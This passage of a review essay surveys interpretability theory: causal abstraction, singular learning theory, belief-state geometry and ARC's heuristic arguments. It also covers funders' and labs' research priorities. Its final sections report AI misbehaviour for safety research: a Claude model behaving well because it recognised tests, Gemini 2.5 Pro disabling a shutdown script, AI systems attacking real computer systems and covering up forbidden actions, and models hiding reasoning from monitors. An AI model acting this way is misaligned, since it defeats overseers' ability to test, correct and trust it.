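The simplest answer to Sutter and colleagues is to keep using linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly nonlinear ways, but that nobody has found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. If such variables are rare, researchers lose little by using only linear maps.

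Linear maps can also find structure that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that rotations can exploit a neuron that has no causal role in the model. In the example with three digits, suppose that one neuron already holds the final answer, *x* + *y* + *z*, and another holds *x* + *y* − *z* but has no effect on anything. Their activations are (6, 0) on the input (1, 2, 3) and (15, 3) on (4, 5, 6). Rotating by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to *x* + *y* and another proportional to *z*. If we replace the first coordinate on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6) and rotate back, the first neuron becomes 12, as the program predicts.

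The same happens for every pair of inputs, so DAS would give a perfect score to the claim that this layer stores *x* + *y* for a later addition. But the addition is already finished, and you could delete the second neuron without changing any answer. Restricting the method to rotations therefore makes false matches harder to produce but doesn't rule them out. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a related problem. If two variables are equal on every input considered, swaps between real runs can't show which one affects the output.

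Other restrictions could come from knowledge of the task. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper whose slides cite Sutter and colleagues' result, proposes taking them from linguistics. One example is vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word have to match. In Turkish, the plural of "ev" (house) is "evler", but the plural of "at" (horse) is "atlar", because "a" is a back vowel and "e" is not. If a language model has a variable for back vowels, switching it should change the ending of every suitable word, including words that the researcher didn't use to find the variable. The memorised names failed this kind of test. The linguistic approach is so far a proposal for experiments.

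Theorists have also tried to allow for several valid maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats alignments as non-unique and compares equivalent interpretations across networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies which changes to a representation are guaranteed to preserve any constructive abstraction that uses the same groups of coordinates. A researcher could then report everything that stays the same under those changes, without choosing a single map.

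### Untrained networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations appeared to correlate with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

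The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. Interchange intervention accuracy already fits this description. The questions are the swaps, the allowed explanations are the alignments, and the error is the share of wrong answers. But researchers usually report a single score, without the uncertainty that comes from testing a sample of swaps or searching for a rotation.

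Researchers would also run the same analysis on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. By luck alone, a trained network would outscore all of 20 such copies 1 time in 21, or just under 5% of the time. Some controls don't require a new network, because researchers can randomise a single block of layers or shuffle the labels. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the powerful map did as well on untrained language models as on trained ones, so a random-weight control would have shown that its score was not evidence of a learned mechanism.

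This control doesn't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because a trained network can score higher than every random copy and still fit two incompatible programs. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and looking for new interventions that would distinguish them. Asking fewer questions would only let more explanations fit.

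*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what researchers may claim. If changing a layer changes how often a model refuses requests, the layer affects refusal for prompts like those in the test. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because another part of the model might also produce refusals. Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change the output, but to call it necessary, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

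In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The researchers attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are wrong.

### Whether the experiments have changed

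The limiting results have visibly changed what theorists write, but there is less sign that they have changed the tools. DAS was restricted to rotations from the start, two years before Sutter and colleagues proved that some restriction was necessary. Researchers had also run causal-abstraction methods on random networks before the theorem and sometimes found scores above chance. The theorem later explained why these precautions matter.

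Researchers have also kept building on the original theory. *CAuSE* (2025), a tool that explains classifiers' decisions in ordinary language, trains with interchange interventions and matches individual neurons to variables in a second model. It appeared five months after Sutter and colleagues' theorem, so the method still appealed to researchers after that criticism. The theorem doesn't make this use of the method a mistake, because it concerns unrestricted maps.

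The most promising candidate for a change in tools is *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees and cites Adolfi and colleagues. But many of its other references are to work on provable explanations of input features, which began before the hardness proofs about circuits, so the move to circuits might have happened without those proofs. *Parasite Features* is a clearer case of influence, because it uses Sutter and colleagues' definitions to study how alignment maps fail, but it tests existing tools rather than replacing them.

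Causal abstraction therefore gave researchers methods, while the proofs of its limits have so far changed caveats and research plans more than everyday experiments. Lin and Liu's audit of 30 papers suggests that even the caveats have not spread far. This could still change, since Sutter and colleagues' theorem is only 17 months old. The easiest sign to spot would be papers that routinely report an untrained network's score next to the trained network's, and test every learned map on names, words or numbers absent from its training data.

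## Research programmes that began with a theory

Causal abstraction began as a definition that researchers later turned into experiments. Three other research programmes also began with a mathematical framework, and their founders then looked for ways to apply it to neural networks. One framework comes from Bayesian statistics, another from the physics of chaotic systems, and the third from an attempt to find something looser than a proof. A theory can correctly predict what researchers find in a network without changing what anyone builds, so the accuracy of its predictions and its influence on practice need separate evidence.

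### Why a simpler solution can win

In the 2000s the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks are models of this kind. For example, you can double the weights going into a ReLU and halve the weights coming out of it without changing any output.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each region of possible weights, based on how well the weights there explain the training data. The region's free energy is the negative logarithm of that probability, up to a constant, so the learner prefers regions with low free energy. For the region around one solution, Watanabe's formula is approximately

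*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss and λ is its learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's coefficient, which describes a whole model, to the neighbourhood of a single solution.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's. For small ε, *V*(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, measured from the solution. If the loss rises as *u*² + *v*², the low-loss region is a disc. Making ε 100 times smaller makes its area 100 times smaller, so λ = 1. If the loss rises as (*u* + *v*)², only the sum matters and the region is a strip. Its area becomes only 10 times smaller, so λ = ½. In an ordinary statistical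 model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

With *n* examples, the learner can rule out weights whose loss is much more than 1/*n* above the minimum. The volume of the remaining weights is about (1/*n*)^λ, and its negative logarithm, λ log *n*, is the second term of the formula.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 30.

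| Training examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 297 |
| 20,000 | 2,099 | 2,097 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,345 |

The simple solution is more probable until the learner has about 20,000 examples, even though the complex one is more accurate. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two. If we ignore the formula's smaller terms, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 19,000 examples and about 57,000 to 1 against it at 21,000.

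The theory therefore predicts that Bayesian learning can proceed in sudden stages. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, and nobody has worked out how gradient descent relates to Bayesian inference in general. The best evidence for a connection comes from a 2023 study of the toy model of superposition. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found that both processes switched suddenly between arrangements of features, and that estimates of λ changed when they did.

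### Stages of training in a small language model

Nobody can calculate *V*(ε) directly for a language model, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the trained weights. Their program starts from the trained network and takes many small steps, each of which combines gradient descent, random noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = (*n*/log *n*) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start).

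With a million examples, an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. If the weights can move a long way without raising the loss, the estimate is low.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. They chose a two-layer, attention-only transformer because Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in that design. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

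| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each single token |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

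Training runs with other random seeds had similar stages. The method lets researchers notice a change without knowing what mechanism to look for. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes only after they had the stage boundaries, and they already knew about induction heads. The results therefore show that the estimate reflects real changes, but the theory did not predict what the model would learn or when.

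One stage also fits the theory poorly. The estimate of λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, whereas in the usual account of sudden switches the learner moves to more complex solutions. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem.

### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the susceptibility, a more detailed measurement that can show which parts of a model respond to which text, as an estimate for the whole model cannot. They disturb the weights as before, but also record the loss on each token. A token's susceptibility is negative if its loss rises by more than average when the overall loss rises, and positive if it rises by less. Disturbing different parts of the model in turn gives each token a list of susceptibilities.

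In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed 780,000 such lists for tokens in the small model Pythia-14M and grouped similar ones together. They found groups for hundreds of patterns, including words that start sentences, the ends of sentences, mathematical notation and pieces of code. A sparse autoencoder also sorts what a model responds to, but it uses activations rather than the effects of changing weights.

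*Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities in the opposite direction, to work out how a change in the training data would change the model's internal structure. According to the theory, if several algorithms fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest λ, so researchers might influence which algorithm a model learns by changing the data. Susceptibilities and the estimate of λ both came directly from the theory.

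### Doubts about the estimates

The estimates depend heavily on how far the program lets the weights move. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measured λ repeatedly for the same trained network and found that the estimate changed steadily with the strength of the pull back toward the starting point. It concludes that researchers should compare estimates only if they used the same settings, and that comparing an estimate with a theoretical value is difficult. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size had to be tuned for each experiment to keep the calculation stable, and it ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003. (Grokking is when a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.)

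Researchers can directly check estimates of the learning coefficient, λ, on deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs or similar functions, because theorists know the true values. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several sampling programs on such networks. The standard one underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions, where many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged, and two popular variants overestimated it at less degenerate ones. The standard program is therefore least accurate at highly degenerate solutions, where singular learning theory matters most.

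Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the most thorough outside test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B closes brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")". They first used ordinary interventions to identify a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs, then checked whether the parts that mattered most to the task also had the highest learning coefficients.

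In the finished model, a part's estimated coefficient predicted the effect of removing it to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where the researchers had not identified a circuit.

Ji and colleagues also found that, under standard settings, the sampling program moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. An estimate made that far from the trained network does not describe its neighbourhood. When they kept the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, Fisher information, an older measure of how steeply the loss curves in each direction, almost entirely determined the estimate. At one typical setting, everything beyond this curvature contributed about 0.03% of the estimate. Researchers could therefore have got nearly the same numbers in this experiment without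 singular learning theory.

During training, the less careful estimate tracked how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which none of the local measurements did. It may therefore be a useful signal of change even when it is not a good estimate of λ.

### Belief states and a predicted fractal

Computational mechanics made a sharper prediction. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and it describes what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. Suppose a hidden machine prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know where the machine is in its cycle. The reader's belief state is the set of probabilities for the three positions, and Bayes' rule updates it after each token:

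1. Before any token, each position has a probability of ⅓.
2. The reader sees a 1. The fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the random bit does so half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely to be the source. The machine's next output is therefore the random bit with probability ⅔ and the fixed 0 with probability ⅓.
3. The reader then sees a 0. The next output is now the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, each with probability ½.

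At steps 1 and 3, the reader gives the next token a 50% chance of being 0, but the chance that the next two tokens are both 0 is 1 in 6 at step 1 and zero at step 3. A network that predicts only one token at a time still needs to distinguish these two belief states, because the difference will affect a later prediction. A theorem from 2001 implies that the best possible recurrent network must preserve all such distinctions, but this is a hypothesis for transformers.

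Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested the theory with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and generates the tokens A, B and C. Any belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each of the three tokens moves the point by its own rule. Applying these rules repeatedly produces a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside larger ones. The researchers could calculate the fractal from the process alone, without looking at any network.

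They trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and recorded the activations of its 64-dimensional residual stream. They then used linear regression to predict the belief state's three probabilities from those activations. The regression's outputs formed the fractal when plotted.

A regression with 64 dimensions to choose from might find almost any shape, so the researchers ran several controls. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the data still produced the fractal on the other 80%. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

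Mess3 has one weakness as a test, because its belief states contain exactly the same information as its next-token probabilities, up to a linear transformation. A network that represented only next-token probabilities could therefore have produced the same picture. Shai and colleagues addressed this with another process, which outputs two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 possible belief states, and the network represented them separately even though many predict the same next token. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31).

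In this second network, the belief states could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. The theory allows this because it requires only that the information be present somewhere in the network. It also doesn't require the information to be represented linearly, and someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing belief states that way. The success of the linear regression is therefore a discovery about trained networks, not a consequence of the theorem.

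### Belief states closer to ordinary text

These experiments used tiny networks trained only on the artificial process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers and several new collaborators tested six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process (for example, "F Q V F Q"), without further training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

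The researchers tested 40 processes and trained linear probes on the last 5,000 letters of each sequence. The best probe for each combination of model and process had an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the part of the activation that the probe read. The models still predicted well when the replacement matched the correct belief state, but predicted much worse when it matched an unrelated one.

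This is better evidence than the original fractal, because it includes interventions and models that nobody had trained for the purpose. However, Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict almost optimally, so the results don't show how often language models track belief states. The inputs were also long strings of random-looking letters, which are very different from ordinary writing.

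Nobody knows the hidden states of ordinary writing, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder, which formed a ring. After each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of changing to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text.

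A linear probe on the new model predicted the ideal belief state with an *R*² of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction could change to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction. Only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the model learned which directions tend to follow each other.

The arrangement of the eight directions gave a clearer result. Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each direction, using only text from before the first switch, and tested whether the averages formed a ring. The correct order fitted better than any of the 2,519 other possible orders, but ranked about average in the control models. This suggests a reason for the circles that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week, which also follow each other in a fixed order. The experiment had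 only one planted variable, with a weak effect on the text, so it shows that such a cause is possible but not that it explains the weekday circles.

### Heuristic arguments and compact proofs

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if that is too rare to see in tests. If a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, finding one by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But if it requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, researchers could estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million runs in total and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸.

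The centre calls this kind of reasoning a "heuristic argument". You assume that parts of a system are independent until someone points out a connection, and then you revise your estimate. For example, if two conditions each hold half the time, you first estimate that both hold together 25% of the time. If someone then shows that they depend on the same input and always agree, you raise the estimate to 50%. A proof can't turn out to be wrong in this way, but it has to allow for every connection that might exist.

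*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a project the centre funded, examined how far actual proofs could go. The team trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers got 99.92% of inputs right on average. Using the algebra of attention heads from Elhage and colleagues, the team worked out that the head finds the largest number by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

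One way to prove that a model is accurate is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Someone who understands the model can check far fewer. In the input (5, 20, 63, 40), for example, the largest number, 63, and the last number, 40, have special roles in the calculation. Gross and colleagues proved that, for this architecture, if the model is right on every simpler input that combines 63 and 40 with only one of the remaining numbers, such as (5, 5, 63, 40) and (20, 20, 63, 40), it is also right on the original. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

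More detailed knowledge allows still shorter proofs, but these guarantee less.

| Proof | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

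The refinement in the last two rows shows how understanding a model improves a guarantee about it. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to the correct answer's score for small numbers and another part subtracts 10, while neither changes the score for large numbers. Their total effect is always 0. A proof that considers the worst case for each part separately can only guarantee a total of at least −10. Accounting for the fact that both parts respond to the same number removes most of the gap between this bound and the true total.

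Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the model. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate description of the model tended to give better guarantees. Researchers could in principle use proof length and guarantee strength to grade explanations, because an explanation that leaves out something important leads to a longer proof or a weaker guarantee. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs revealed nothing new about how the models worked.

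The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Any explanation leaves out many small effects, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. For example, 100 leftover effects of size 0.01 add up to 1 in the worst case, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. The gap grows as errors pass through more matrices. When they simplified each of the head's matrices separately, the errors were small, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

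A heuristic argument would handle this noise by assuming that the errors are independent. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes the method as a way to point at part of a system and treat it as noise. The failure of the proofs is therefore a good reason to try heuristic arguments, though it isn't evidence that they work.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples.

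Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input and answers yes or no, and the explanation shows that only the first 10 bits matter. The algorithm can then try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and calculate the exact average. Sampling 1,024 random inputs would typically give an error of about 1.6 percentage points. In the worst case, the centre hopes only to match sampling, but it expects to do much better on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

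An explanation in this sense may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read, a major difference from nearly all other interpretability research. The centre proposes to build the explanation alongside the network during training. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses one difficulty with this. A language model learns facts such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", and an explanation has to accept some of these without explaining them further. The centre hopes that a suitable training objective could determine which ones, much as ordinary training determines what a model should memorise.

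The centre has made the most progress on networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs, then approximates the same statistics for each layer in turn. In 2025 the centre reported that the algorithm could compete with sampling in experiments. It also reported having a sketch of a proof, and a partial solution for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The centre had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained language models. According to the summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internals beat simple sampling, but the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

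The matching sampling principle is a conjecture about which algorithms exist, so it doesn't predict what researchers will find inside a particular trained model. Its advantage over the centre's earlier work is that anyone can check whether an algorithm beats sampling.

### Use outside the groups

Singular learning theory has spread furthest of the three. Researchers have estimated learning coefficients or susceptibilities in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and in a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's structure forms during training, as its own research area and present the learning coefficient as a successful measure of complexity. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes the exchange of tools with other approaches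 as a future possibility. Ji and colleagues' results give outsiders a reason to be cautious, because Fisher information is already a standard tool and may serve much of the same purpose.

Computational mechanics has the best record of prediction but has given other researchers less to use. They can test for belief states with the linear probes and interventions they already had. The theory adds a precise target for the probe, but researchers can calculate that target only if they know the process that generated the text. Jerpelea had to plant a hidden variable to get such a target. For natural language, the full set of belief states would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Models would therefore have to compress it, and Shai and colleagues did not predict how.

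The Alignment Research Center's work has the least visible influence on other interpretability researchers. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, recalls that the centre was known for being unusually theoretical, while mechanistic interpretability seemed more approachable. The centre has since opened part of its problem to outsiders through a public contest, launched with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve its estimation algorithms for random networks. Entrants don't have to accept the theory behind those algorithms, so the contest could produce a better method even if few people adopt the wider programme.

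All three theories gave their developers methods or experiments, but there is little sign that they redirected other researchers' work. The toy model of superposition probably spread more easily because it addressed a problem that outside groups already had, and they could try the proposed remedy on an existing model with familiar software. Researchers don't yet need a learning coefficient, a belief state or a heuristic argument to label a model's features or find a circuit.

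## How funders and laboratories weigh theory against experiment

Theorists need funding for work that may not lead to a usable tool for years. The amount spent on interpretability theory is hard to estimate because the largest published funding calls cover AI safety as a whole. But funders have been fairly specific about the results they want from theory.

### What funders ask of theory

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. It planned to award roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), recommends thorough experiments over mathematics wherever an experiment can answer the question. Theory is left for questions that experiments can't settle, such as whether any possible input would make a model misbehave,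 since nobody can try every input. Open Philanthropy expected theory to become more necessary as models improve, partly because researchers may have reason to distrust what advanced AI systems tell them.

The conditions differed by topic.

| Topic | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|
| Theory of what training tends to produce | Realistic assumptions, and a check that real networks don't commonly violate the claims |
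| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Preferably test cases where brute-force sampling can supply the true answer |
| Toy models of an unexplained phenomenon | A named phenomenon in language models, and a reason to care about it |
| More transparent architectures | A language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, and a test of whether it is easier to interpret |

The first condition would be hard for most recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to meet, because their assumptions are difficult to check on a real model. Open Philanthropy also set a high standard for transparent architectures, a topic it thought had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

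Open Philanthropy was keener on estimating rare misbehaviour, one of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. The problem comes from the Alignment Research Center, where Jacob Hilton and a co-author had compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to trigger the behaviour, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's activations and uses it to estimate how often the behaviour would occur. Importance sampling did better on present models, but Open Philanthropy still preferred extrapolation because, in future models, it might work on behaviours too rare for any sampling method to find.

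The guide also encouraged people using powerful probes to run the same probe on a randomised model. Theorists later recommended this control for causal abstraction, but the call predates Sutter and colleagues' theorem, and the guide cites earlier probing experiments.

The other large fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025. It began with £15 million (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*) and grew quickly. The institute says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or very roughly £450,000 each. It lists Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers.

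The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports theory in general more than interpretability theory. The UK government put two theoretical computer scientists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, on the fund's advisory board. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a summary for applicants, lists the research priorities from most theoretical to most empirical. Information theory and cryptography come first, then computational complexity. Interpretability is eighth, just before benchmark design. Many of the fund's detailed questions concern scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. A complexity theorist who wants to work on neural network circuits could still apply, because the institute welcomes projects outside the problems it describes.

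Smaller programmes also support theorists. The Alignment Research Center funded the work on compact proofs, and the Iliad Fellowship provides mentors to researchers working on questions such as what a circuit is.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025. On 1 December it announced a larger change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Neel Nanda and other team members explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

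Nanda and his colleagues recommend choosing a safety goal, finding a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. In their main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector might itself have contained something related to misalignment, but Nanda and his colleagues doubt this. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite the years of work that had gone into them.

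The team gives two main reasons for changing course. Newer models do things worth studying that older ones hardly did, such as scheming or recognising tests, and progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing. SAEs still left large errors, networks compensated when researchers removed a component, and models now reached their answers through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools. The team also lists superposition as an obstacle, so the toy model of 2022 may have had some indirect influence. But the team relied on its own experience and doesn't credit any theorem. Adolfi and colleagues' hardness proofs were already over a year old, and would have been a natural argument against trying to find every minimal circuit in a large model.

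Google DeepMind's team reports that in 2024 it measured progress on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew what a smaller, nonzero error meant or how small it had to be. The team thinks it learned far more from trying to use SAEs for particular tasks, and doubts it could have confidently lowered their priority otherwise. A theorem relating reconstruction error to usefulness would have helped, but none existed.

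*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still accepts theory on certain terms. It holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because these models are so artificial that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. But it also says that a complicated method from singular learning theory would be "fantastic" if it verifiably worked. A proxy task can be a single prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The prediction that altered keys would let a one-layer transformer learn from context would qualify, provided understanding in-context learning served some safety goal.

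Its advice on deadlines is less favorable to theory. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an exploratory project is working, and recommends extending that period at most once if the project has no proxy task. Conjecture's first SAEs gave inconclusive results on a real language model in December 2022, and clearer results came only the following autumn. A strict deadline could have ended that work. The team does allow longer periods when experiments are slow, though, and it might reply that SAEs proved less useful than people had hoped.

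### Anthropic's shift a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had also hoped to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates more on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science on how models think and generalise.

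One reason is that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor models, which is to read their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second reason is that demand for investigations is growing. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey points out that explaining such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

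Both reasons come from changes in what models do, not from theory. The first also weakens one part of Google DeepMind's case. In 2025, Nanda's team investigated why the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took precedence, and clarified the prompt. After that, it always complied. They did not need to examine the model's internals. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, this approach will work less often, and researchers will depend more on methods that read activations. Theorems about what researchers can establish with such methods would then matter to more people.

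### The case for understanding models completely

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had helped to introduce TopK SAEs, replied to Google DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal views. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. With proper debugging software, a programmer can see many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects advanced AI to differ greatly from current models, and he argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

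Gao agrees that researchers need regular feedback from experiments, but thinks that ambitious work already has it. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. He also sees progress. The circuit for indirect objects that researchers found in 2022 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. In OpenAI's models with sparse weights, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity, although OpenAI trained those models specifically to be interpretable.

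One commenter doubted that complete understanding is possible even in principle, because no person can keep all the details of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would also require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network, which is close to the problem Gross and colleagues had with proofs. Another commenter defended Gao's position, arguing that optimising a model against a simple monitor makes the model more likely to hide its reasoning from that monitor, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

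Gao mentions singular learning theory and computational mechanics as promising directions, but most of his argument is about experiments. He and Nanda's team disagree about how complete an explanation has to be, but neither wants researchers to wait for theorems. Cammarata is also optimistic about understanding models fully, and proposes to do this by studying neurons directly and running very large numbers of experiments.

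### Whether basic science should have to prove itself early

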